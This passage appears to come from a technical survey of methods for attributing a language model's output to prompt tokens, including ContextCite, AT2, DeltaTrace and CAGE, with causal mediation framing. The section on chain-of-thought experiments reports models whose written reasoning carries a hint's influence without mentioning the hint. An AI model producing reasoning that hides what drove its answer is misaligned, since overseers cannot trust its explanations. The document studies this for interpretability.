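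Fixing the prefix can also raise a prompt feature's score. Take the function $f(u_1, u_2) = u_1 u_2$ from earlier, with $u_1$ as the prompt and $u_2$ as the prefix, both equal to 1. From a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives the prompt one half. With the prefix fixed at 1, the gradient with respect to $u_1$ is 1 along the whole path, so the prompt gets 1. The function is 0 for a blank prompt whether the prefix is 0 or 1, so the total stays the same and the prompt takes over the prefix's half. Nguyen originally described fixing the prefix as redistributing its share among the prompt tokens, which is wrong whenever the total changes.

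The ranking of the prompt tokens can change too. Suppose the model has already copied a fact M from the prompt into its output. M adds 3 to the next token's score if the copy is missing and nothing if it is present. Another fact, N, adds 1 in both cases. Local Shapley values average over both cases, giving 1.5 to M and 1 to N. With the copy fixed in place, M gets 0 and N still gets 1, so N ranks first. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if prompt and prefix contribute separately, so that $f(x,y) = g(x) + h(y)$, and language models rarely behave that way.

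### How far the rankings differ in practice

Nguyen made this comparison with Integrated Gradients on the OLMoE model and the 120 factual questions described earlier. In one run, the prefix could receive attribution, and it received 29% of the absolute total. In the other, Nguyen held the prefix fixed. Nguyen then ranked the prompt tokens in each attribution map. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63. Their five highest-ranked tokens had an overlap of 0.56, which means they shared fewer than three of the five on average.

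An analyst who hid the prefix's scores would therefore often point to different prompt words than one who fixed the prefix. But the figures do not isolate the effect of asking a different question, because the two versions of Integrated Gradients also start from different inputs. The fixed-prefix version starts from blank embeddings for the prompt followed by the prefix's real words, while the local version starts from blank embeddings for both. Neither input resembles ordinary text, and the model may respond to them in ways that have little to do with the actual prompt.

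Numerical error in the approximation may also cause some of the reordering, because OLMoE's choice of expert sub-networks can change abruptly as the embeddings change along the path. On 60 of the questions, Nguyen found that the attributions failed to account for a median of 47% of the change in score, even with 200 steps. Freezing the choice of experts reduced this to 17%.

### The self-attribution fallacy

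Nguyen gives the name self-attribution fallacy to a misreading of local maps, in which someone takes the credit given to the generated prefix as an answer to a question about the prompt. (The term has another use: in *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), self-attribution is a model's own statement of which information it relied on.)

In Nguyen's example, a model summarises a document and names an entity that is not in the document. To find out why, an analyst runs Integrated Gradients on the hallucinated token, with the document and the unfinished summary as input. The summary's preceding words get most of the attribution and the document gets little. The analyst concludes that the document did not cause the error and that the model produced the name from its own earlier words.

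An analyst who wants to know what in a document led to an invented name may not find the answer in a single token's attribution map, which holds the earlier output fixed. Suppose the document reports that the mayor opened a bridge, without naming her, and the summary reads "Mayor Ellen Carter opened the bridge". The map for "Carter" correctly shows "Ellen" as a strong predictor. But the document's sentence about the mayor may be the reason the model was writing a mayor's name at all.

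One solution, which Nguyen recommends, is to explain the whole hallucinated span and hold fixed only the words before it. The score is the log-probability of "Ellen Carter" given the document and the summary through "Mayor", and only the document's tokens can receive attribution. If the analyst instead held fixed everything before "Carter", "Ellen" would stay in place in every run, and the document might again appear to have little effect.

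The other fix is to explain the whole summary from its first word, again with the document as the only eligible input. The document can then also receive credit for the words that led up to the name, including the choice to mention the mayor. This suits an analyst who wants to know how the document shaped the summary. It is less precise about the error, because the two invented words contribute only two or three terms to a long sum of log-probabilities.

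High attribution under either repair would show that a passage made the name more likely, not that the passage supports the name. The analyst's original conclusion may still be right, but it needs other evidence. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) describes a suitable check, which compares a summarisation model's next-word predictions when it has no document, part of it, or all of it, after confirming that the model copes with partial input. If the model predicts the invented name equally well without the document, the document had little influence on that word except through any effect it had on the words before it.

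### When the prompt has already shaped the prefix

The prompt may have influenced a token even if its score is low with the prefix fixed. In the running example, K gets only 0.054 for the second A. But K also raised the probability of the first A from 0.50 to 0.90, and the model is far more likely to write A after an A than after a B. So K has a small direct influence on the second word, which is its effect when the text in between stays the same, and a mediated influence through the first word. Prompt-conditioned attribution measures only the direct influence.

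Statisticians call such a quantity a controlled direct effect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins was already studying these contrasts in 1986. He asked whether an earlier treatment would still affect the outcome if everyone received the same later treatment. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, writes the average effect as

$$\mathrm{CDE}_z = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}\,]$$

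Here $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ and $x^*$ are two values of the cause, and $z$ is the value at which the experimenter sets the mediator, the variable through which the cause may also affect the outcome. In the running example, the cause is whether K is present, the mediator is the first word, and the outcome is the log-probability of the second A. The deletion score of 0.054 is the controlled direct effect with the first word set to A. When the prompt has many features, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the controlled direct effect of the whole prompt, $f(x,y) - f(x',y)$, among those features.

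The effect of K depends on the value at which the mediator is fixed. With the first word set to B, the effect is $\ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.693$, almost 13 times as large. Pearl makes the same point with a drug that works only in the presence of aspirin, so it has no effect if the experimenter fixes aspirin intake at zero but has one at a higher dose. A prompt-conditioned score therefore applies to the recorded prefix and may be quite different for another output the model could have written from the same prompt.

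Direct and mediated influence may also have opposite signs. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely, so it may raise the risk directly and lower it indirectly. An instruction in a prompt could likewise raise a word's probability directly but lower it indirectly, by leading the model to write a sentence in which the word no longer fits.

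Holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect. Pearl notes that fixing the mediator leaves only the direct path, and that there is no variable one could fix to block the direct path instead. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter has to change the mediator, for instance by giving it the value it would have had under the other condition. This is difficult with patients because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated under otherwise identical conditions. It is easier with a language model, which can be run on any combination of prompt and prefix.

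### Experiments with generated text as the mediator

*Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes mediation analysis in which the mediator is an activation inside the model. Other researchers have used generated text as the mediator, in particular the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This reasoning is part of the answer's generated prefix, so these experiments show how much prompt-conditioned attribution of an answer can miss.

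In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) changed the question but kept the original reasoning. For example, they replaced "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with a question about Neptune, while the reasoning was still about Vulcan. The resulting drop in accuracy is the direct effect of the question. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original question and swapped in the reasoning for the altered question. The table shows both effects in percentage points of accuracy.

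| Task | Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | ChatGPT | 9.1 | 15.3 |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | GPT-4 | 22.2 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | ChatGPT | 1.0 | 56.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GPT-4 | 30.0 | 21.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 27.4 | 21.1 |
| Causal understanding | GPT-4 | 48.0 | 29.1 |

The ChatGPT result on mathematics illustrates the mistake. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the problem lowered accuracy by only about one point. The problem would therefore seem almost irrelevant to the answer, even though the reasoning was itself a solution to that problem. These models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 showed a different balance on the same task, so the table is evidence of how widely the two effects can vary, not a guide to current systems.

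A hint is a more limited change to the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and studied reasoning that did not mention the hint. Let $x$ and $x_h$ be the prompt without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes in each case, and $p$ the probability of the hinted answer. Their direct and indirect effects are averages over questions of

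$$\mathrm{NDE} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

The N stands for "natural", because the mediator takes a value that the model produced under one of the two prompts. In Pearl's scheme, a natural direct effect keeps the mediator as it was before the change. Here, that is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint.

Someone explaining a reply that the model actually wrote under the hint would start from the other side. They would fix the hinted reasoning $c_h$ and delete the hint, and the score, expressed as a probability, would be

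$$p(x_h, c_h) - p(x, c_h) = \big[p(x_h, c_h) - p(x, c)\big] - \mathrm{NIE}$$

The bracket on the right is the full change the hint causes when the reasoning is allowed to change with it. On this scale, prompt-conditioned deletion therefore leaves out exactly the indirect effect that Zaman and Srivastava measured.

They found that this omission matters. With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the hinted answer differed significantly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets in the main experiment. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two datasets and smaller for Gemma-3 4B on two. The direct effect generally dominated when metadata in the prompt stated the answer outright, and the indirect effect dominated when black squares marked it. For the larger Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the reasoning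 written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

A hint's influence can build up over many sentences of a model's reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had written when given a hint towards a wrong answer, and placed it after the same question without the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and let the model continue 100 times from every cut. The hinted answer became more common as the model received more of the reasoning, usually gradually rather than in a jump at one sentence. The prefix therefore carried the hint's influence even though the hint was no longer in the prompt. Because Macar and colleagues chose 40 problems on which the hint had worked, and for each one picked a text that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, their results don't measure how often a prefix carries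 influence this way.

In other cases the answer depends little on the generated reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports tests that replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. For 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases, which suggests that the models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that models often depart from a simple chain in which the instruction determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer. Examples in the prompt strengthened that chain, while fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened it.

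*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also tested the effect of replacing the model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning. This replacement changed answers more often than removing the reasoning did. On a task about anachronisms, it changed more than half of the answers for every model, even though reasoning contributed least to accuracy there. A model may therefore follow a misleading prefix even when it didn't need its own reasoning to reach its answer. Swapping in different text shows how that text can affect the answer, but a separate test, such as removal, is needed to find out whether the answer depended on the model's original words.

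## How can a whole passage of output be explained?

Someone who wants to know where a paragraph of a summary came from is not asking about any single token in it. Span-level attribution explains all the tokens of a passage together. If the passage runs from position $a$ to position $b$ of the output, the score is the log-probability of the recorded passage, given the prompt and whatever the model wrote before it:

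$$F(x) = \sum_{t=a}^{b} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

As in the attribution contract, only the prompt is eligible for attribution, and the recorded output stays fixed. Re-scoring that output under a changed prompt takes one run of the model, whatever its length, because the model can process all the known tokens at once. Generating a new passage would take one run per token.

In the running example, the output A A has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 with K present and 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45 with K masked. K therefore makes the recorded output 1.9 times as likely, and its attribution is

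$$\phi_K = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.50} + \ln\frac{0.95}{0.90} = 0.588 + 0.054 = 0.642$$

K is the only eligible feature, so deletion and Shapley values agree here.

### When the tokens' attributions add up

The two terms in this sum are K's prompt-conditioned attributions for the first and the second word. They add up to the attribution for the span because deletion is linear in the score, which means that the attribution for a sum of scores is the sum of the attributions:

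$$\phi_i\Big(\sum_t f_t\Big) = \sum_t \phi_i(f_t)$$

Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients have the same property, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. Shapley values have it too, because they are weighted sums of differences in the score. With any of these methods, an analyst can make a table with a row for each prompt feature and a column for each output token, and later add up the columns for any passage.

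The columns must all use the same masking or baseline, and each must hold the generated prefix fixed. Adding up local attributions gives a different result. K's local Shapley value is 0.588 for the first word, which has no prefix, and 0.374 for the second. These add up to 0.962, which is 1.5 times K's effect on the log-probability of the output.

Additivity also depends on the score. Some methods explain the joint probability of the passage, or its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Papers often call the log-odds the logit of the probability, but it is different from the logit that the model computes for each token in its vocabulary. The table shows how deleting K changes each score.

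| Score | First word | Second word | Sum of the two | Both words as one span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.588 | 0.054 | 0.642 | 0.642 |
| Probability | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Log-odds | 2.197 | 0.747 | 2.944 | 1.975 |

Log-odds are less of a problem for long passages than they appear from the table. They equal $\ln p - \ln(1-p)$, and the second term is close to zero when $p$ is small. A passage of 100 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each has a joint probability of about 2 in 10 billion, so its log-odds and log-probability are nearly equal. The two differ for short answers with a probability close to 1.

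Leave-one-out deletion also ranks the features the same way under all three scores, because the scores rise and fall together. The top feature is always the one whose removal leaves the recorded passage least probable. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients combine score changes from many different inputs, so their rankings can change with the score.

Additivity also fails if the analyst takes absolute values before adding. A feature that contributes +1 to one token and −1 to the next has no net effect on the passage, but its absolute values add up to 2.

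### Explaining part of an output

The passage to be explained is often one sentence in the middle of a reply. The model's output before that sentence then stays fixed in every run, but the score does not include the probability of that earlier output.

In the running example, the score for the full output includes a term for the first word, and K gets 0.588 for making that word more likely. The score for the second word alone doesn't include that term, so K gets only 0.054, for its direct influence. These two attributions add up to K's attribution for the whole output, so the 0.588 is missed only if the analyst looks at the second word and ignores the first.

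*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "context attribution" for tracing a model's response to parts of the text supplied with a question. It treats a selected statement in this same way, as a run of tokens whose probability depends on the context, the question and the response so far. A source that influenced only the earlier part of the response will therefore probably score low, like the sentence about the mayor in the earlier example. As in that example, starting the span earlier recovers the influence but gives a less specific answer.

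### Long passages and surprising tokens

Every token's log-probability has the same weight in the sum, but some change much more than others. If masking a sentence lowers the probability of one name from 0.9 to 0.001, that token contributes 6.8 nats to the change in the sum. A hundred other tokens whose probabilities each fall from 0.99 to 0.98 contribute only about 1 nat together, so the sentence's attribution score for the passage mostly measures its effect on the name.

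A token's contribution to a prompt sentence's score depends on how much masking the sentence changes the token's log probability. An improbable token contributes nothing if its probability is 0.001 with or without the sentence. The contribution can also be negative. If the model happened to pick a word with a probability of 0.02, and masking the sentence would have raised that to 0.5, the word adds −3.2 nats to the sentence's score, which could cancel the sentence's support for dozens of other tokens.

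In a long passage, many small effects can add up to more than one large effect. An instruction about tone may slightly alter the probability of every token. If each token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the log-probability of a 500-token passage falls by 11.2 nats, which is more than the name contributed. The instruction would then rank above the sentence that supplied the name. That ranking is correct for the passage as a whole but may not be what the analyst wanted to know.

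Dividing the score by the number of tokens shrinks every feature's attribution by the same factor, so it does not solve this problem. Scoring only selected tokens, such as names and figures, changes the features' relative attributions. Each feature's attribution is still a sum over the selected tokens, but the explanation covers only those tokens, so the analyst has to say which ones were included.

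Attributions for passages of different lengths are also hard to compare. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on the same words of the question as the answer itself. They used the summed log-probability to attribute more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations of those answers, from two Llama models. An explanation could be 400 tokens long, so its attributions were not comparable in size with those of a short answer. They therefore measured agreement in two ways that ignore overall size, using cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of the attributions, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their ranking. Spearman correlation separated better explanations from worse ones more clearly.

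The result depended heavily on how they divided the score. On a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between answer and explanation for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.18 with LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly masked inputs, and 0.42 with a variant of Integrated Gradients. When they trained the models to give explanations that agreed better with their answers, the improvement carried over to other subjects, but not from one attribution method to the other. Specifying the same score for both passages was evidently not enough to determine whether the passages relied on the same words.

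### Estimating the effect of removing sentences

If a document has 98 sentences, there are $2^{98}$ ways to keep some and remove the rest. ContextCite randomly samples a few dozen of them and fits a simple formula to the results.

1. Divide the context into $d$ sources, by default its sentences.
2. Draw a random vector $v$ of zeros and ones, in which each source has an even chance of a 1. Delete the sources marked 0 from the text.
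3. Re-score the recorded response after the shortened context and compute the log-odds $g(v)$ of its joint probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to obtain $n$ such results.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from which sources were present. The weight of each source is its attribution.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w^{\top} v_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

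The constant $b$ is the prediction when no source is present, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough for a good fit. Ordinary regression cannot find a unique solution for 99 unknowns from 32 results, but LASSO can if only a few sources matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether this holds for summaries and question answering, counting a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability of the response by a factor of at least two. They found that a given statement usually had only a few relevant sources.

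In the Antarctica example, two sentences accounted for most of the response, and removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model suits that case. It suits repeated facts less well. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the log-odds rise by $c$ if at least one of them is present. If we fit the linear model to all four combinations without a penalty, each sentence gets a weight of $c/2$. This is more informative than leave-one-out deletion, which gives both sentences zero. But the linear model predicts that removing one sentence lowers the log-odds by $c/2$, when in fact they don't change.

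Pramanik and colleagues object to ContextCite's sensitivity to this redundancy and to the amount of computation it needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried single words as sources too, so Pramanik and colleagues are not quite right to object that the method works only on sentences. Smaller sources do require more computation, however, because there are more weights to estimate.

ContextCite's attributions are not additive over tokens, because the log-odds of a joint probability are not a sum over tokens and because LASSO is not linear in the score. Its penalty may set a source's weight to zero for each of two sentences separately but not for the two together. In the running example, without a penalty, K's attribution would be 1.975 for the whole output and 0.747 for the second word. These are correct attributions of a different score, so they are not comparable with the 0.642 and 0.054 found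 above.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require facts from several documents, and summaries of news articles. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring sources and measured how much the response's log-probability fell. In another, they deleted sources at random and checked whether the summed scores of the remaining sources correctly ranked the effects. Both tests match what the method is designed to estimate. The researchers report that the method identifies the responsible sources effectively, and that answers improved when they gave the model only the most relevant sources and let it answer again.

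A high score is a reason to read the source, but it does not show that the source supports the statement, as with the invented name in the summary. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model misreads a sentence and writes something false. ContextCite should point to the misread sentence, whereas a method that looks for supporting evidence might find nothing.

### Predicting the effect from attention

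ContextCite needs a new set of deletions for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang et al.) presents AT2, which needs deletions only once per model. AT2 uses the attention weights that the model already computes as it generates text.

Averaging these weights over all heads is an old shortcut that is accurate for some models and badly wrong for others, because individual heads differ too much. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about an American football kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances in the match report, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the text. AT2 therefore learns how much each head should count.

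For a source $s$ and a passage $Y$, let $\mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the tokens of $s$, added up over those tokens and averaged over the tokens of $Y$. The attribution of the source is

$$w_s = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell h}(s)$$

The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ are the same for every source and every text, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 of them. To learn them, AT2 removes random subsets of sources from each training example and re-scores the recorded output as ContextCite does. It then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed attributions of the remaining sources predict the measured effect. AT2 can then apply the formula to the attention weights for a new response without removing any sources.

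Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that run many deletions for each example and is several times more efficient. Using AT2 to remove unimportant parts of the context also improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document.

The attention a model pays just before it writes a token does not depend on which token it then picks, so for a one-token target AT2 would give the sources the same attributions whether the model wrote "21" or "27". Longer passages partly avoid this problem, because each word affects the attention the model pays while writing the next. The averaging also gives each token equal weight, so a single surprising name cannot dominate as it does in a sum of log-probabilities. AT2 uses indirect evidence to estimate the effect of deleting sources, so a user who needs the actual effect for a particular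 response still has to measure it.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it replies, AT2 can also attribute the final reply to sentences of that reasoning. This falls outside span-level attribution as defined here, because the sources are the model's own earlier text and exclude the original question. The result shows which steps of the reasoning led to the conclusion, but not which part of the prompt led to those steps.

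### Dividing the exact change in the score

ContextCite and AT2 both approximate the effect of removing sources. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from a measured effect and divide it up exactly. DeltaTrace runs the model twice on the same recorded response. The first run uses the original prompt $x_1$. The second uses a reference prompt $x_0$, in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every token under examination. The amount to divide is

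$$\Delta F = F(x_1) - F(x_0)$$

DeltaTrace then works backwards through the network from the score to the input, much as the gradient calculation does. The difference lies in the slopes. A gradient uses the slope of each operation at the actual input. DeltaTrace uses the slope of the straight line between the operation's values in the two runs, known as a secant. For an operation that turns a number $a$ into a number $h$, this slope is

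$$\frac{\Delta h}{\Delta a} = \frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}$$

The function $1 - \max(0, 1-u)$ from the first section shows the benefit. Its gradient at $u = 2$ is zero, but the function rises from 0 to 1 between $u = 0$ and $u = 2$, so the secant slope is 0.5. Multiplying this slope by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1.

Some operations multiply two quantities that both change between the runs. In an attention layer, for example, the output is the product of the attention weights $P$ and the vectors $V$ that the layer reads. DeltaTrace splits the joint part of the change equally, which amounts to using the average of the two runs for each factor:

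$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

The bars denote averages. When the calculation reaches the input, each token has a slope for every coordinate of its embedding. Multiplying the slopes by the change in the embedding and adding up the products gives the token's attribution $A_i$. Every step preserves the amount being divided, so that

$$\sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

The attributions can be positive or negative, and an analyst can sum them over a sentence or a paragraph of the prompt.

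Completeness does not make the individual shares unique. For the product $u_1u_2u_3$, with all three features equal to 1 and a reference of zeros, Shapley values give each feature a third. If a network multiplies $u_1$ by $u_2$ and then the result by $u_3$, the equal split gives one half to $u_3$ and one quarter each to $u_1$ and $u_2$. The attribution depends on the order in which the network combines the features, even though the function is symmetric in them. Liang and colleagues therefore describe their slopes as relative to the chosen allocation rules.

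The DeltaTrace paper tests the method on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples published alongside FlashTrace, a method that traces importance back through the response in repeated steps. The main measure in the table is a deletion score, which tracks how much of the response's score remains as the test masks the highest-ranked tokens, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the annotated evidence was among the 10% of tokens that each method ranked highest.

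| Task | Deletion score, DeltaTrace | Deletion score, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up 2 keys (MQ-Q2) | 0.072 | 0.068 | 67% | 46% |
| Look up 4 keys (MQ-Q4) | 0.145 | 0.113 | 47% | 40% |
| Look up 8 keys (MQ-Q8) | 0.429 | 0.352 | 14% | 8% |
| Find 8 values of one key (MV-V8) | 0.116 | 0.183 | 25% | 20% |
| Questions needing several facts (MoreHopQA) | 0.070 | 0.128 | – | – |
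| Mathematics problems (MATH) | 0.232 | 0.349 | – | – |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks, with its largest gain over FlashTrace on mathematics. It lost on all three tasks that ask for several keys at once, and two further methods also beat it on the one with eight keys. Yet it found more of the annotated evidence than FlashTrace did on those three tasks. Liang and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. Perhaps it arises because the attributions divide up the effect of masking everything at once, whereas the deletion test masks the top tokens first and leaves the rest in place. Those two effects may differ considerably when there are several facts to retrieve.

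The pattern was similar on Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces some of its attention layers with a form of memory that uses fewer resources. DeltaTrace had the better deletion score on 9 of 13 tasks and again did worse on all three tasks with several keys. On a second deletion measure, which also takes the size of the attributions into account, DeltaTrace did better on every task except the one with eight keys.

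The test suits DeltaTrace better than its competitors because it masks tokens with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses and re-scores the same full response that DeltaTrace explains. A long row of end-of-sequence tokens is also unusual in a prompt, so part of $\Delta F$ may reflect the model's reaction to that row rather than the loss of the masked information. This affects the total as well as the shares, so dividing the total exactly cannot correct it.

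On 16 examples, DeltaTrace took 11.4 seconds in total and used 18.8 GB of memory, while the fastest version of FlashTrace took 12.2 seconds and used 21.5 GB. Integrated Gradients would need tens or hundreds of gradient calculations for the same response, and would still only approximate the total.

### Two other scores for a passage

HETA, described earlier for single tokens, also has a version for passages. Pramanik and colleagues name the joint log-probability as its target, but they obtain the attribution by adding up HETA's scores for the $K$ tokens of the passage, which starts at position $T$:

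$$\mathrm{Attr}(x_i) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} M_{T+k}[i]\,\big(\beta\, S_i^{(T+k)} + \gamma\, I_i^{(T+k)}\big)$$

$M$ is the flow of attention from the prompt token to the target position, $S$ is the curvature, $I$ is the divergence that results from masking the token, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. HETA is additive over tokens by definition, but the quantity it adds is not the change in log-probability. None of the terms can be negative, so a prompt token that makes one word more likely and the next less likely gets credit for both.

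Changing the last word of the output can change the log-probability score but leaves the divergence term the same. In the running example, masking K produces a divergence of 0.368 at the first word and 0.017 at the second, a total of 0.385. If the model had written A B instead of A A, these divergences would be the same, because they compare whole distributions and the first word is still A. K's log-probability attribution would fall from 0.642 to −0.105, because K makes B less likely after A.

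Pramanik and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.81 for HETA on passages, averaged over four models, compared with 0.63 for the next best method and 0.55 for ContextCite. F1 measures how well the words a method selects overlap with the expected words, on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score does not show that the size of a word's attribution predicts what happens to the passage when the word is removed. The computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained.

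All the methods so far delete a prompt token or put something meaningless in its place. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead treat the token as unknown. They keep its position and average over every token that could have stood there. For a prompt $x$ and a recorded response $y$, the attribution of token $x_i$ is

$$A_i = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{w} p(y \mid x_{i \to w})\; B(w)}$$

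Here $x_{i \to w}$ is the prompt with token $w$ in place of $x_i$, and $B(w)$ is the probability that $w$ is in that position, given the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule gives $B(w)$ from an autoregressive model, which predicts each token only from the text before it. The calculation multiplies each candidate's probability, given the text before it, by the probability that the text after it follows, then scales the products to sum to one.

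This procedure, called marginalising the token out, avoids the doubt about placeholders, since most of the weight goes to prompts that are plausible under the model. It also changes what the score measures, which is now how much a token adds to the information in the rest of the prompt. Because the average includes the original token, a token that is easy to guess from the rest of the prompt gets a low score even if the output depends heavily on it. Suppose K is a single token, its only possible alternative has the same effect as masking it, and its probability given the rest of the prompt is 0.8. The average probability of the output is then 0.8 × 0.855 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.774, and K's attribution is ln(0.855/0.774) = 0.100 instead of 0.642. $A_i$ cannot exceed $-\ln B(x_i)$, which is 0.223 in this case.

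A negative score means that the recorded response would be more probable, on average, with other tokens in that position. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a prompt that began with the word "Passage", followed by a sentence about the Cassini space probe and a question about when it was launched. The model's reply was muddled. The model splits "Passage" into two tokens, and the second had a negative score. The most likely replacement for it would have turned the word into something close to "Sentence". When they started the prompt with "Sentence", the model answered coherently.

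Computing the score takes many runs because each position in the prompt requires a re-scoring for every token in the vocabulary. Shilpika and colleagues suggest, however, that the most probable candidates may be enough. They tested eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters, on seven short prompts. In most comparisons on six of the models, the score did better than five established methods or came close to them. Seven short prompts are too few to show how the score would perform on the long documents for which ContextCite and DeltaTrace were designed.

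## How can influence that runs through earlier output be traced to the prompt?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A local attribution map of the answer then gives most of the credit to the reasoning and little to the prompt. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this on a single example, in which Qwen3-8B answered a question whose relevant facts were scattered through a long text. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. They also ranked the prompt tokens alone, and found 26% of the relevant ones in the top 10% when the model answered directly, but under 10% of them when it reasoned first.

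Prompt-conditioned attribution measures only the prompt's direct influence, so it misses influence that runs through earlier output. An analyst can trace that influence in stages, from the answer back to the reasoning it relies on, and then from that reasoning back to the prompt sentences behind it. Several recent methods do this by chaining scores computed on the recorded text, without generating new text.

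### Summing influence over every path

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, start from a table with a row for each generated token or sentence and columns for everything that came before it. They call the usual way of explaining a passage "row attribution". This method adds up the passage's rows, ignoring the columns for the model's own output.

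Row attribution leaves out the prompt's effect on the reasoning when the passage is only the final answer, because the sum then excludes the reasoning's rows. Walker and Ewetz propose CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) for this case. When the passage is the whole response and the scores are changes in log-probability with the output fixed, the sum includes the prompt's effect on the reasoning.

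1. Apply any attribution method to each generated sentence, scoring all the text before it. This gives the table $T$.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(T_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_k \max(T_{ik}, 0)}$$

3. Find every path from a generated sentence back to a prompt sentence, multiply the weights along each path, and add up the products. With zero rows for the prompt sentences, one matrix formula does this for all pairs at once:

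$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

4. Read the prompt's scores from the row of $Y$ for the sentence to be explained. For several sentences, add their rows.

$I$ is the identity matrix, and $A^n$ covers the paths with $n$ steps. The series ends because every step leads to earlier text.

Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, K and D, and the model writes two sentences in reply. The weights below are invented and separate from the running example.

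| Sentence explained | K | D | First output sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output sentence | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Second output sentence | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Judged by its direct scores, the second sentence relies more on D than on K. But 0.7 of its weight is on the first sentence, which came mostly from K. Adding the two routes gives

$$K: 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66, \qquad D: 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

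The traced scores reverse the order. Each score is also the probability that a random walk ends at that prompt sentence. The walk starts at the second output sentence, moves to earlier sentences according to the weights, and stops when it reaches the prompt. Since it always ends there, the prompt's scores add up to 1.

Walker and Ewetz also print the calculation for a single row as a sum:

$$a_\tau = A_\tau + \sum_{i<\tau} A_{\tau i}\, A_i$$

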